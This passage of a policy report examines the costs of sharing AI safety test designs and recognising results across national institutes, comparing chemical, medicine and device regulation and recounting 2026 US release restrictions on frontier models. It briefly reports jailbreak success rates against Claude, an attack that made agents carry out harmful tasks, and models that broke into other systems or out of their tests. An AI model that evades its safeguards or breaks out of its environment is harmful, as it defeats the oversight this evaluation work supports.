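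If the institutes work separately, they use 40 units on four designs and 48 on 24 runs, or 88 in total. If they share a design but each still tests every model, they use 10 on the design, 5 on coordination and 48 on runs, or 63 in total. If they also accept one another's results, they need only six runs, and the total falls to 27. Sharing the design therefore saves 25 units, and accepting one another's results saves another 36. If every government insisted on running the common test itself, they would achieve only about two fifths of the possible saving.

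The share of the savings that comes from a common design depends on how long the design lasts. If the institutes had to write a new test for every model, testing one model would take 48 units of work separately, 23 with a shared design, and 17 with recognition as well. Sharing the design would then account for 25 of the 31 units saved. Changing tests every quarter, as Hassabis wants, would make a shared design relatively more valuable. Runs that take more work would make recognition relatively more valuable. If each run took 10 units instead of 2, as it might when experts probe a model by hand for weeks, recognition would account for 180 of the 205 units saved on six models.

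Institutes can also make runs cheaper without anyone's agreement. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps a test running where the result is uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

The example leaves out the developers' own work. If each run took 1 unit of a developer's staff time, the developers would together spend 24 units whether governments tested separately or shared a test design. The total would fall to 6 only if governments recognized one another's results. A company that asks for a common test to save itself work therefore needs that recognition, which is much harder to arrange than a shared set of questions.

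### When a second test is worth paying for

Some repetition is useful because a second test can catch a danger that the first one missed. Suppose each test misses a real danger 20% of the time. If two tests fail independently, both will miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if the institutes run the same flawed test twice, they may still miss the danger 20% of the time, because the flaw that caused the first miss also affects the second run. Most pairs of tests would probably fall somewhere in between. If half of each test's misses came from a shared flaw, both tests would miss the danger about 11% of the time.

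The table adds a fourth arrangement, in which two institutes each design a test and run it on all six models, and the other two institutes accept the results.

| Arrangement | Cost | Chance that every test misses the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Four designs, every institute tests every model | 88 | 0.16% if the tests fail independently |
| One design, every institute tests every model | 63 | Up to 20% |
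| Two designs, results recognised | 49 | 4% if the tests fail independently |
| One design, results recognised | 27 | 20% |

On these figures, running two different tests and accepting each other's results costs governments less than each running the same test, and could catch far more problems. Repeating a single test in every country would give governments the least for their money.

Repeating the same test design catches mistakes in how it is carried out. In the institutes' 2024 exercise with Llama 3.1, Singapore's mathematics score rose by more than six points after the three teams compared their software.

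Extra tests also produce extra false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and one warning is enough to delay a launch, two independent tests will delay almost 10% of harmless models. Governments that want a second test therefore have to decide what to do when the results conflict.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

British and American testers worked together on two models before their release in late 2024, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They called both exercises joint, but each institute ran its own tests. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes these tests as "separate but complementary". (US AISI was CAISI's name at the time.) The institutes divided the work on Claude as follows:

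| Subject | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Five sets of public multiple-choice questions | Results not published |
| Hacking | 40 public tasks | 47 tasks, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks in improving machine-learning models | Software, machine-learning and reasoning tasks, many of them adapted from METR's |
| Safeguards | Public harmful requests, with public methods of getting round refusals | Some of the same requests and three other sets, with public and private methods |

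According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the institutes helped each other improve their methods and interpret their findings. They gave Anthropic their initial results before it released its model. Their agents worked in much the same way, and both institutes practised on separate tasks before running the scored ones. For o1, US AISI also adapted its hacking tasks to run on Inspect, UK AISI's software.

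This saved some design work, but public tests probably saved more. Researchers at Stanford University had assembled the 40 hacking tasks used in the American tests, and METR had written many of the tasks that Britain used for software and reasoning. Both institutes could use this material without an agreement between their governments. UK AISI also wrote private tasks to represent particular kinds of misuse and to keep the answers out of models' training data. These are harder to share because each additional government that holds them makes a leak more likely.

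The safeguard tests overlapped most. Both institutes used HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and both concluded that users could routinely get round Claude's refusals. One method that UK AISI had developed against the previous version got the new model to comply with 78% of the HarmBench requests tested on the first attempt and 98% within five. The American institute used variants of publicly known methods. A government that had already seen one of these results would have learned little from the other. But UK AISI also tested agents, and found that a simple attack raised their score for carrying out harmful tasks from 6% to 71%.

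The institutes tested similar hacking skills with different tasks. The new Claude scored slightly below the best comparison model in the American test (32.5% against 35%) but above it on the British tasks suited to a "cybersecurity apprentice" (36% against 29%). Each gap amounts to a single task, 13 against 14 out of 40 in the American test and five against four out of 14 in the British one, so running both tests was useful mainly for showing that neither result should be given much weight.

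The o1 results make a better case for separate tests. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the American tasks, against 35% for the best comparison model, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. o1 showed no such advantage on the British tasks. On the apprentice-level tasks, the summary gives o1 36% and the best comparison model 46%, while the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives both 46%. Whichever figure is right, a government relying only on the British tasks might have overlooked o1's skill in cryptography.

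The two governments also brought different experts. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American team with its hacking tests of o1, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. For its tests of Claude, the British team had consulted the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, about its questions on criminal activity. A country that accepted the other's result would save money but lose its own specialists' contribution.

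Both teams also worked on the same practical problems. The early version of o1 often made mistakes when it used software tools or formatted its answers, so the institutes adjusted their agents and then had to rerun the full set of tests. If one institute had tested the model for both, only one team would have had to do this.

The joint exercises also did not let developers work with just one outside tester. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that METR assessed the upgraded Claude as well, so the company worked with three organisations on one model.

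Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much effort the joint tests saved. To produce one, the institutes and the developer would need to record their staff hours and computing costs, then compare the totals with those for similar models tested separately. The totals would have to include time spent on coordination. For the Llama exercise, technical experts from three countries met every week during October and November 2024, according to NIST.

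An institute that avoided repeating a test could spend the money on testing the next model more thoroughly, so its total spending might not fall. Both institutes wrote that they could have tested more with more time and resources. They also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to have a person do it, and warned that this may have made the models look less capable than they were. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that it chooses subjects partly to avoid duplicating work elsewhere, but it also sees "immense and compound value" in approaching the same problem from several angles.

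Even for their shared report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI took one of their two main tests, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University instead of writing it themselves. The model was also already publicly available, so the institutes did not need to share confidential access to it. A joint evaluation of an unreleased American model would be harder.

### Scale AI's offer to test once

In 2025 Scale AI and the American institute agreed to develop tests that could, in principle, save test runs and developers' time. A company of any size could have Scale test its model once and then choose whether to share the results with the institutes in the international network. Scale compared the tests to those that measure whether students are ready for college. It argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be expensive and slow and probably still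 could not meet demand.

A common test could work like a college entrance exam, which a student takes once and many universities accept, each setting its own entry mark. Governments could accept one measurement of a model and still disagree about how much danger to allow. But under Scale's agreement, no institute promised to accept a result, and any of them could repeat the test. A company could also keep a bad result to itself.

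Tests of mathematics, reasoning and AI coding, the subjects Scale named in its announcement, are easier to share than the tests governments care most about. Scale called its approach efficient but didn't estimate how many hours or how much money it would save, and it sells evaluations, so it had an interest in saying so. We have to look outside AI for measured savings.

### Chemicals

The best-known figure comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its members must accept safety data on a chemical from any other member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its rules of good laboratory practice. Seven other countries, including India and Brazil, have joined the system. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that the programme built around it saves governments and industry about €310 million a year, after subtracting just over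 €8 million for staff, travel and meetings.

The OECD reached this figure by comparing what companies spend on testing with what they would spend without the system. About two thirds of the gross saving comes from new pesticides. Roughly 11 reach the market each year, and testing one costs about €21.5 million, so testing all 11 once costs €236.5 million. The OECD assumed that companies sell each pesticide in an average of 3.5 regions, and that without the system, regulators in each additional region would reject 35% of the data. Repeating those tests in the other 2.5 regions would cost €236.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35, or about €207 million.

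The 35% is an estimate that the OECD derived from industry surveys in April 2018, not an observed rate, and companies that benefit from the system have some reason to give a high figure. If other regions would reject only 10% of the data, the annual saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million. That is still several times the cost of the whole programme, so the system very probably saves money. But the total saving is much less certain than its precision suggests. The OECD considers its assumptions conservative, and it left out the benefit of selling products sooner, which industry sources think could be worth about as much as the avoided tests. OECD's *Testing of chemicals* still gives the annual saving as €309 million, years after the surveys.

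Some of the programme's savings do not depend on recognition. For new industrial chemicals, the OECD attributes about €5 million of a €45 million saving to methods that predict a chemical's properties from its structure or from similar chemicals, without running the test. Together with recognition, these methods spare almost 33,000 laboratory animals a year. In AI, a cheap test that reliably predicted the result of an expensive one would also save every institute money, but UK AISI does not yet know when its quick tests can do this.

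Countries in the system share data but make their own decisions. Two governments can accept the same study of a pesticide's toxicity, and one can approve the product while the other bans it. Of the four layers of a common test, they share the method and the report but not what a result triggers. The same arrangement may be a realistic aim for AI, since the institutes have made little progress on what should follow a result.

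Most of the saving comes from a few products that are very expensive to test, and the most advanced AI models roughly fit that description. Recognition could therefore be worthwhile even if only a dozen such models appeared each year.

### Medicine factories

The recognition of factory inspections between the European Union and the United States provides evidence of what regulators have actually done. Before 2017, inspectors from both sides sometimes visited the same medicine factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record, according to the FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration. The two sides had signed an agreement in 1998 that covered these inspections, but they never fully implemented it, as EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) recounts. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency.)

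The second attempt, which took effect in November 2017, required much more preparation. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) describes how FDA experts began travelling to Europe in 2014 to watch officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 member states. The FDA also needed each regulator to commit to confidentiality, so that they could exchange unpublished reports, and to show that it had rules against conflicts of interest. It approved the countries in stages, starting with seven in November 2017 and finishing with Slovakia in July 2019.

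By December of that year the FDA had put off 157 inspections in Europe after reading its partners' reports. It cut its routine inspections there by 25%, according to its annual report on drug quality for 2019, as quoted in the trade article *MRA*. These figures are better evidence than the OECD's estimate because they count actual decisions not to visit a factory. They do not show how much money the agency saved after five years of preparation, or whether inspectors overlooked more faults.

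In the year to September 2025, the FDA relied on 368 routine inspections by foreign regulators in the EU, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. It also carried out 199 routine inspections there itself, and 28 more because of complaints or suspected problems. The FDA's own inspections were not all duplicates, because they included makers of medical devices, which the agreement does not cover. The agency would probably not have carried out all 368 of the other inspections itself that year, so it probably saved fewer visits than that.

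The FDA recognised no foreign inspections in China and India, and made almost 400 routine visits there itself. European authorities did not consider relying on FDA inspections outside the United States until October 2025, and they decide case by case. The agreement also excludes some products, including human vaccines and experimental medicines, and both sides reserve the right to inspect in each other's territory at any time.

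Recognition has also removed some laboratory work. Since July 2019, European importers have not had to retest human medicines made in the United States, provided that the manufacturer carried out the required checks there and certifies each batch. This is the nearest equivalent in medicine to testing an AI model once, although batch tests check a medicine against an approved recipe, which AI testers usually don't have for a model.

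Measurements like the FDA's are rare. The agency asked the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study similar agreements around the world. Some were many years old, but the committee found surprisingly little data on how well they worked. It recommended that regulators choose and track indicators. AI institutes could do this from the start, while people still remember how long separate testing took.

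### Medical devices

A shared check can cost some companies more than the separate checks it replaces. Under a third system, the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved private auditor examines a manufacturer's quality controls once, and the audit counts in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Canada made the programme compulsory for most types of device in January 2019 and closed its own scheme. *Barrier to Entry*, an article about Canadian patients' access to new devices, cites reports that the new audits often cost two to three times as much as the old ones, and that certification frequently costs between $35,000 and $80,000 a year.

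A company that sells in all five countries may still save money, because one expensive audit replaces several cheaper ones. A small manufacturer that sells only in Canada pays to meet requirements that would otherwise not apply to it. A common AI test could have the same effect if governments agreed on it by combining everything each of them wanted to test. OpenAI and Google could spread the cost over many countries more easily than a start-up with customers in only one.

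Halfway through a three-year pilot, only 45 manufacturers had volunteered, against a target of 330, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. The pilot did better at approving auditors, and met a target for this, according to the FDA's final report. But approved auditors reduce duplication only if manufacturers use them and regulators then drop their own audits.

Regulators have not always replaced their national systems with a shared one. In the interview *Industry perspective*, a device maker complained that Brazil, Japan and the United States still ran their own systems alongside the shared one. The manufacturer also said that a German company might wait years for an audit because the auditors had too little capacity. This is one manufacturer's opinion, but CAISI has also struggled to recruit. If four governments rely on one overstretched tester, a delay there holds up a launch in all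 four countries.

The audit also covers only part of what a regulator needs to know. *The Shape of Medical Devices Regulation in the United Kingdom* notes that quality controls are only one of the things authorities assess before they allow a device onto the market. Similarly, a government that recognised one AI test would still have to examine whatever that test omitted, such as how a model behaves in the country's own language.

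### What AI testing lacks

The OECD's test guidelines specify how a laboratory should carry out a study. The AI institutes have comparable guidance only for their simplest tests, and even for those, evaluators choose the number of attempts and how much computing power to use. As long as those choices can determine whether a model passes, a government that accepts a foreign result also accepts the foreign evaluators' judgement about how many attempts and how much computing power are enough.

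Regulators of chemicals and medicines also check one another's inspection programmes. OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* explains that every ten years a team from other countries visits each national programme that monitors laboratories, and that companies can report a government that rejects a valid study. The AI institutes have learned much about one another through joint exercises, but no outside team checks their work against an agreed standard. UK AISI found on its own that some of its 2024 tasks had not run the planned number of times, and that it might have counted technical failures as failures by the model.

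A decision adopted in 1981 legally binds OECD members to accept data that meet the rules. The AI network's guidance is voluntary, and its members have not promised to accept test results that follow it. A company considering a foreign test therefore cannot know whether it will have to take another at home.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle for AI than for medicines. The FDA could arrange to read confidential reports on how a factory makes tablets. An AI test may contain classified knowledge about weapons, and even in the 2024 joint exercises Britain did not publish its biology results. Britain and America may be able to share such material privately, but Kenya or Brazil would have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

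Chemicals also have the advantage of staying the same, so a study of a pesticide remains useful as long as companies sell the same substance. Factories change, so regulators return to inspect them, but developers can alter an AI model within days. The institutes warned in 2024 that an updated version of either model they had tested might give different results, and the o1 they tested did not yet have all the safeguards planned for its release. A recognition agreement for AI would have to define how large a change makes an old result invalid.

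Building trust took years in each of these fields. OECD countries began working together on chemicals in 1971 and adopted their binding decision ten years later. Europe and the United States took 21 years to go from their first agreement on medicine factories to full recognition for human drugs. An AI test can be out of date within months, which is too little time to build trust in it, so governments would have to trust the competence of the institutes that write and revise the tests.

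## What happened when the United States wrote a common test in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the White House drew up the kind of procedure developers had been requesting, for models that are good at hacking. The White House has kept the text secret, so outsiders have to judge the procedure from the order behind it, press reports, court papers and how two companies were treated while officials were still writing it.

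### The order of 2 June

Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify.

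Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether a model it was developing would be covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early. Under the order, the government could have access for up to 30 days before the developer planned to give the model to other trusted partners. Press reports usually give the public launch as the end of this period, but the launch might come later.

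The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the work. The Commerce Department, through NIST, was only to be consulted. The order does not mention CAISI, the body that OpenAI wanted to run the federal test.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed several possible gaps in the design. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order also relied on existing budgets. Companies that did take part might face probing questions about how they had built and trained their models, and attackers would have a reason to target the federal computers that stored the answers.

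### Anthropic's withdrawn models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. It applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing the models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, Bloomberg, 2026).

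Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the directive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". Apparently a report from Amazon about a way around the safeguards prompted it, and officials applied no formal test or agreed threshold. They also acted after the launch, when customers were already using the models. The criticism of the procedure is fair, but it does not show that officials were wrong about the danger.

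Anthropic disputed the order but did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models. It wanted that power to rest on a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and to work with the government on release procedures for current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had therefore accepted a government role in its future launches a month before the framework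 was ready.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, and asked the company to do so. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, about 20 government-approved companies received GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

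OpenAI's own tests had placed the model below the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The model found flaws in the software behind two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox, but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gave the limits of such tests as one reason for a phased release. But Sam Altman wrote at the time that OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government intervened. The company agreed to the restriction as a short-term step, said that it should not become the "long-term default", and hoped to work out a "repeatable process" with the administration. The broad release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

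Technology companies had bet heavily on Trump's promise to leave AI alone. By the end of June, some in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

### From the July talks to a finished framework

On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials were negotiating with developers over benchmarks, timelines and who could use new models at home and abroad. An announcement seemed possible within a week but took a month, during which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft.

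On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been completed by its 1 August deadline. Rozen reported that the announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies sent people to Washington to review the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the text was final. Court papers have since listed a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

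The fullest account of its contents is Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, which relies on other press reports and on people familiar with the process. On this account:

- The framework covers models that are closed (the developer does not release the weights), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
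- Developers should submit a model when it is as close as possible to launch, and not an early version.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed records of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff.

If Nolan is right about the last point, the framework restricts companies' internal use of unreleased models, which most proposals for pre-release testing do not cover. This limit would also burden developers, who increasingly rely on their best models to do their research.

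The late submission date is harder to defend, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during development.

### What the administration has refused to publish

The order makes the test and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework, so many observers expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

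Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The two sides reached an agreement in September and Protect Democracy narrowed its request, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

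In a letter of 30 October, officials refused to release any part of the 30 records they had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include the framework and a draft executive order from May that officials said covered the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are nearly all emails telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. Their dates run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving recipients five weeks before they finished the framework and more than six weeks after. The framework's text was still secret in early November, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed.

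The government says disclosure could do grave damage to national security. It also cites a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of the company customer lists from which officials chose the trusted partners, and the privacy of advice to the President.

Some of these reasons are good. Secrecy stops developers from training on the NSA's hacking tasks or aiming just below its threshold. Publishing the tasks or the threshold might also show foreign governments which attacks the agency fears most. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to find the companies that held a powerful hacking tool nobody else had.

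The same reasons do not obviously apply to the procedure. The order already gives the length of the access period and names the agencies, and an attacker would gain little from learning who signs off on a review or how a developer can challenge the result. The government may have had better grounds for withholding particular passages, but it claims it cannot safely release even one sentence of the seven pages.

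### Complaints from smaller developers and from left and right

The large developers at least knew what they were being asked to do. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. But a person familiar with the August meeting told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Smaller developers and those that release their models openly worry that the rules will shape the market without their input.

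The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. This spares their developers a review and might help them catch up with the leaders, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights also do not know whether they could choose to submit a model. The gap also affects security. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who thought the framework was never going to suit advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. A voluntary American test probably could not have reached them anyway.

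In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories included the Center for American Progress and Common Cause, on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets. The signatories accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress needed to read the framework before writing its own law.

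### Whether this is licensing

The order expressly creates no licensing system, under which a company could not release a product until the government gave permission. An analysis in Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it cites no existing law that would allow such a system and Congress had not passed a new law.

Critics reply that officials achieved the same result without a formal licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary programme a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime as early as 26 June. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) said the restrictions on GPT-5.6 showed that the government had not been singling out Anthropic.

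Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, makes the argument in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the administration had come to determine the standards for new models, who could have them early and when the public could have them. OpenAI may have agreed to the government's request, but it did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, which appeared on 13 October in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

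"Licensing" describes what happened in June better than it describes the August framework. Before the framework existed, Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI received a request that it would have been risky to refuse. To show that the framework works as a licence, critics would need a case in which a developer declined the review and the government stopped its launch. No such case is public, but the threat of a blocked launch may be enough to keep developers from declining. Anthropic in particular knows that Commerce can bring its restrictions back.

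Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. Conner wants Congress to pass a law that attaches conditions to that power, including public disclosure and court review. Without them, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. This example is hypothetical, but nobody outside the government can currently rule it out.

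### What developers got of what they asked for

**Known criteria.** A developer can ask whether a particular model is covered, which is useful in the months before a launch. This is less useful for deciding what to build next year, because an answer about one model does not reveal the criteria. "State-of-the-art" also depends on what competitors release, so a model covered in August could be exempt by December.

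Developers know even less about what happens after a bad result. The order specifies no consequence, so they have only June to go by, when one company had to withdraw its models and another had to limit its launch.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do secret work for the Pentagon, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would keep the test secret while giving companies more reason to believe the result, though the paper notes that another assessor would add time.

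The 30-day limit is the clearest thing developers gained. It caps the government's access before a model goes to trusted partners, but the order sets no limit on the time between that step and the public launch. If a developer used the full 30 days and then kept the model in limited release for 13 days, as happened with GPT-5.6, the public would get it 43 days after the government. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not use it to sue if officials took too long. OpenAI had wanted the deadline written into law.

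Anthropic and OpenAI waited for similar periods, 19 days and 13, but Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using, while OpenAI could plan a smaller launch. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's work for the military, which made some observers suspect the administration's motives. If officials had applied published criteria, Anthropic could have used them to show unfair treatment, or the government could have used them to answer the charge. The August framework might prevent this from happening again, but three large developers saw a draft, while most of their smaller rivals have not seen the framework at all.

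The government divided responsibility for AI evaluation among several bodies instead of using one process. The order of 2 June gave the NSA the decision on coverage. Later that month, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, while two White House offices dealt with OpenAI. Under the framework, officials from several parts of the administration conduct the reviews, and CAISI has its own testing agreements with five developers. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to take charge so that the public can see and question its work.

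Completing the review also does not protect a developer from the other agencies, because the order leaves their existing legal powers intact. A company could give the government its model for 30 days, launch it with no objection from the reviewers, and still receive an export-control directive from Commerce the following week.

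## Whether one authority accepts another's test

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later the Financial Times reported that American organisations had been able to test the model before launch, but UK AISI had not. The two countries had no mutual recognition agreement, and the US government did not publicly offer Britain its findings instead. Under such an agreement, UK AISI's lack of early access might hardly have mattered, because Britain would have received the American results and could then have decided whether to test further.

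### What Britain missed

The Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model that a developer had kept from UK AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That is doubtful, since the press reported in 2024 that three of the four leading developers had not given the institute the early access it wanted. By 2026, however, the institute had come to expect that access, and it had published its results for Mythos Preview in April.

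British testers still had some access to the new model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the same day, and the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and goes only to approved organisations. UK AISI could study Fable as any customer could once it was on sale, but Fable's refusals would hide some of what the underlying model could do. The institute needed Mythos to test those hidden capabilities, and it needed access before launch if its findings were to affect the release.

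The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). In private, officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models.

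Anthropic did not explain its decision. Its launch announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. This does not fully account for leaving out UK AISI. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that UK AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also limited that model to American organisations. Ticong adds that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests. A pause would not explain why American testers kept their access, though it would have been understandable after a summer in which several models broke out of their tests.

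### One decision or a policy

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the report "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that relies on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thought it "unserious" for Britain to base its AI strategy on UK AISI beyond the next two years. The Next Web raised the possibility that Anthropic had instead made a one-off decision about one model, and proposed to judge by the company's next launch.

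Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and the company Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. The list is incomplete, so UK AISI's absence from it is only weak evidence that the institute did not test the model. But Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

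Two days after the launch, Politico reported a likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which had helped restrict GPT-5.6 in June, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before it let partners have the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

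So the policy was the government's. Anthropic could in principle have refused the request, but it had learned from the June export controls that refusing was risky. Officials also had to approve the partners to which Anthropic and OpenAI gave their most capable models. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

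UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so the policy the official described cannot always have kept Britain out of pre-release testing. American reviewers may have finished with Astra early enough for UK AISI to test it before release, or officials may have applied the rule less consistently than the statement suggests.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. The next day he confirmed that testing would continue and said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the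 arrangement would last, he said a country dependent on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model, has a section on testing by UK AISI, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The institute was therefore working with Anthropic's most capable models again about a month after the reversal.

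McBride's prediction looks too gloomy so far, since the restriction lasted about six weeks. But he was right about who controls access. Britain lost access because of one request from a White House office and regained it through lobbying. Neither country adopted a rule that would prevent a repeat at the next launch.

### The European Union's position

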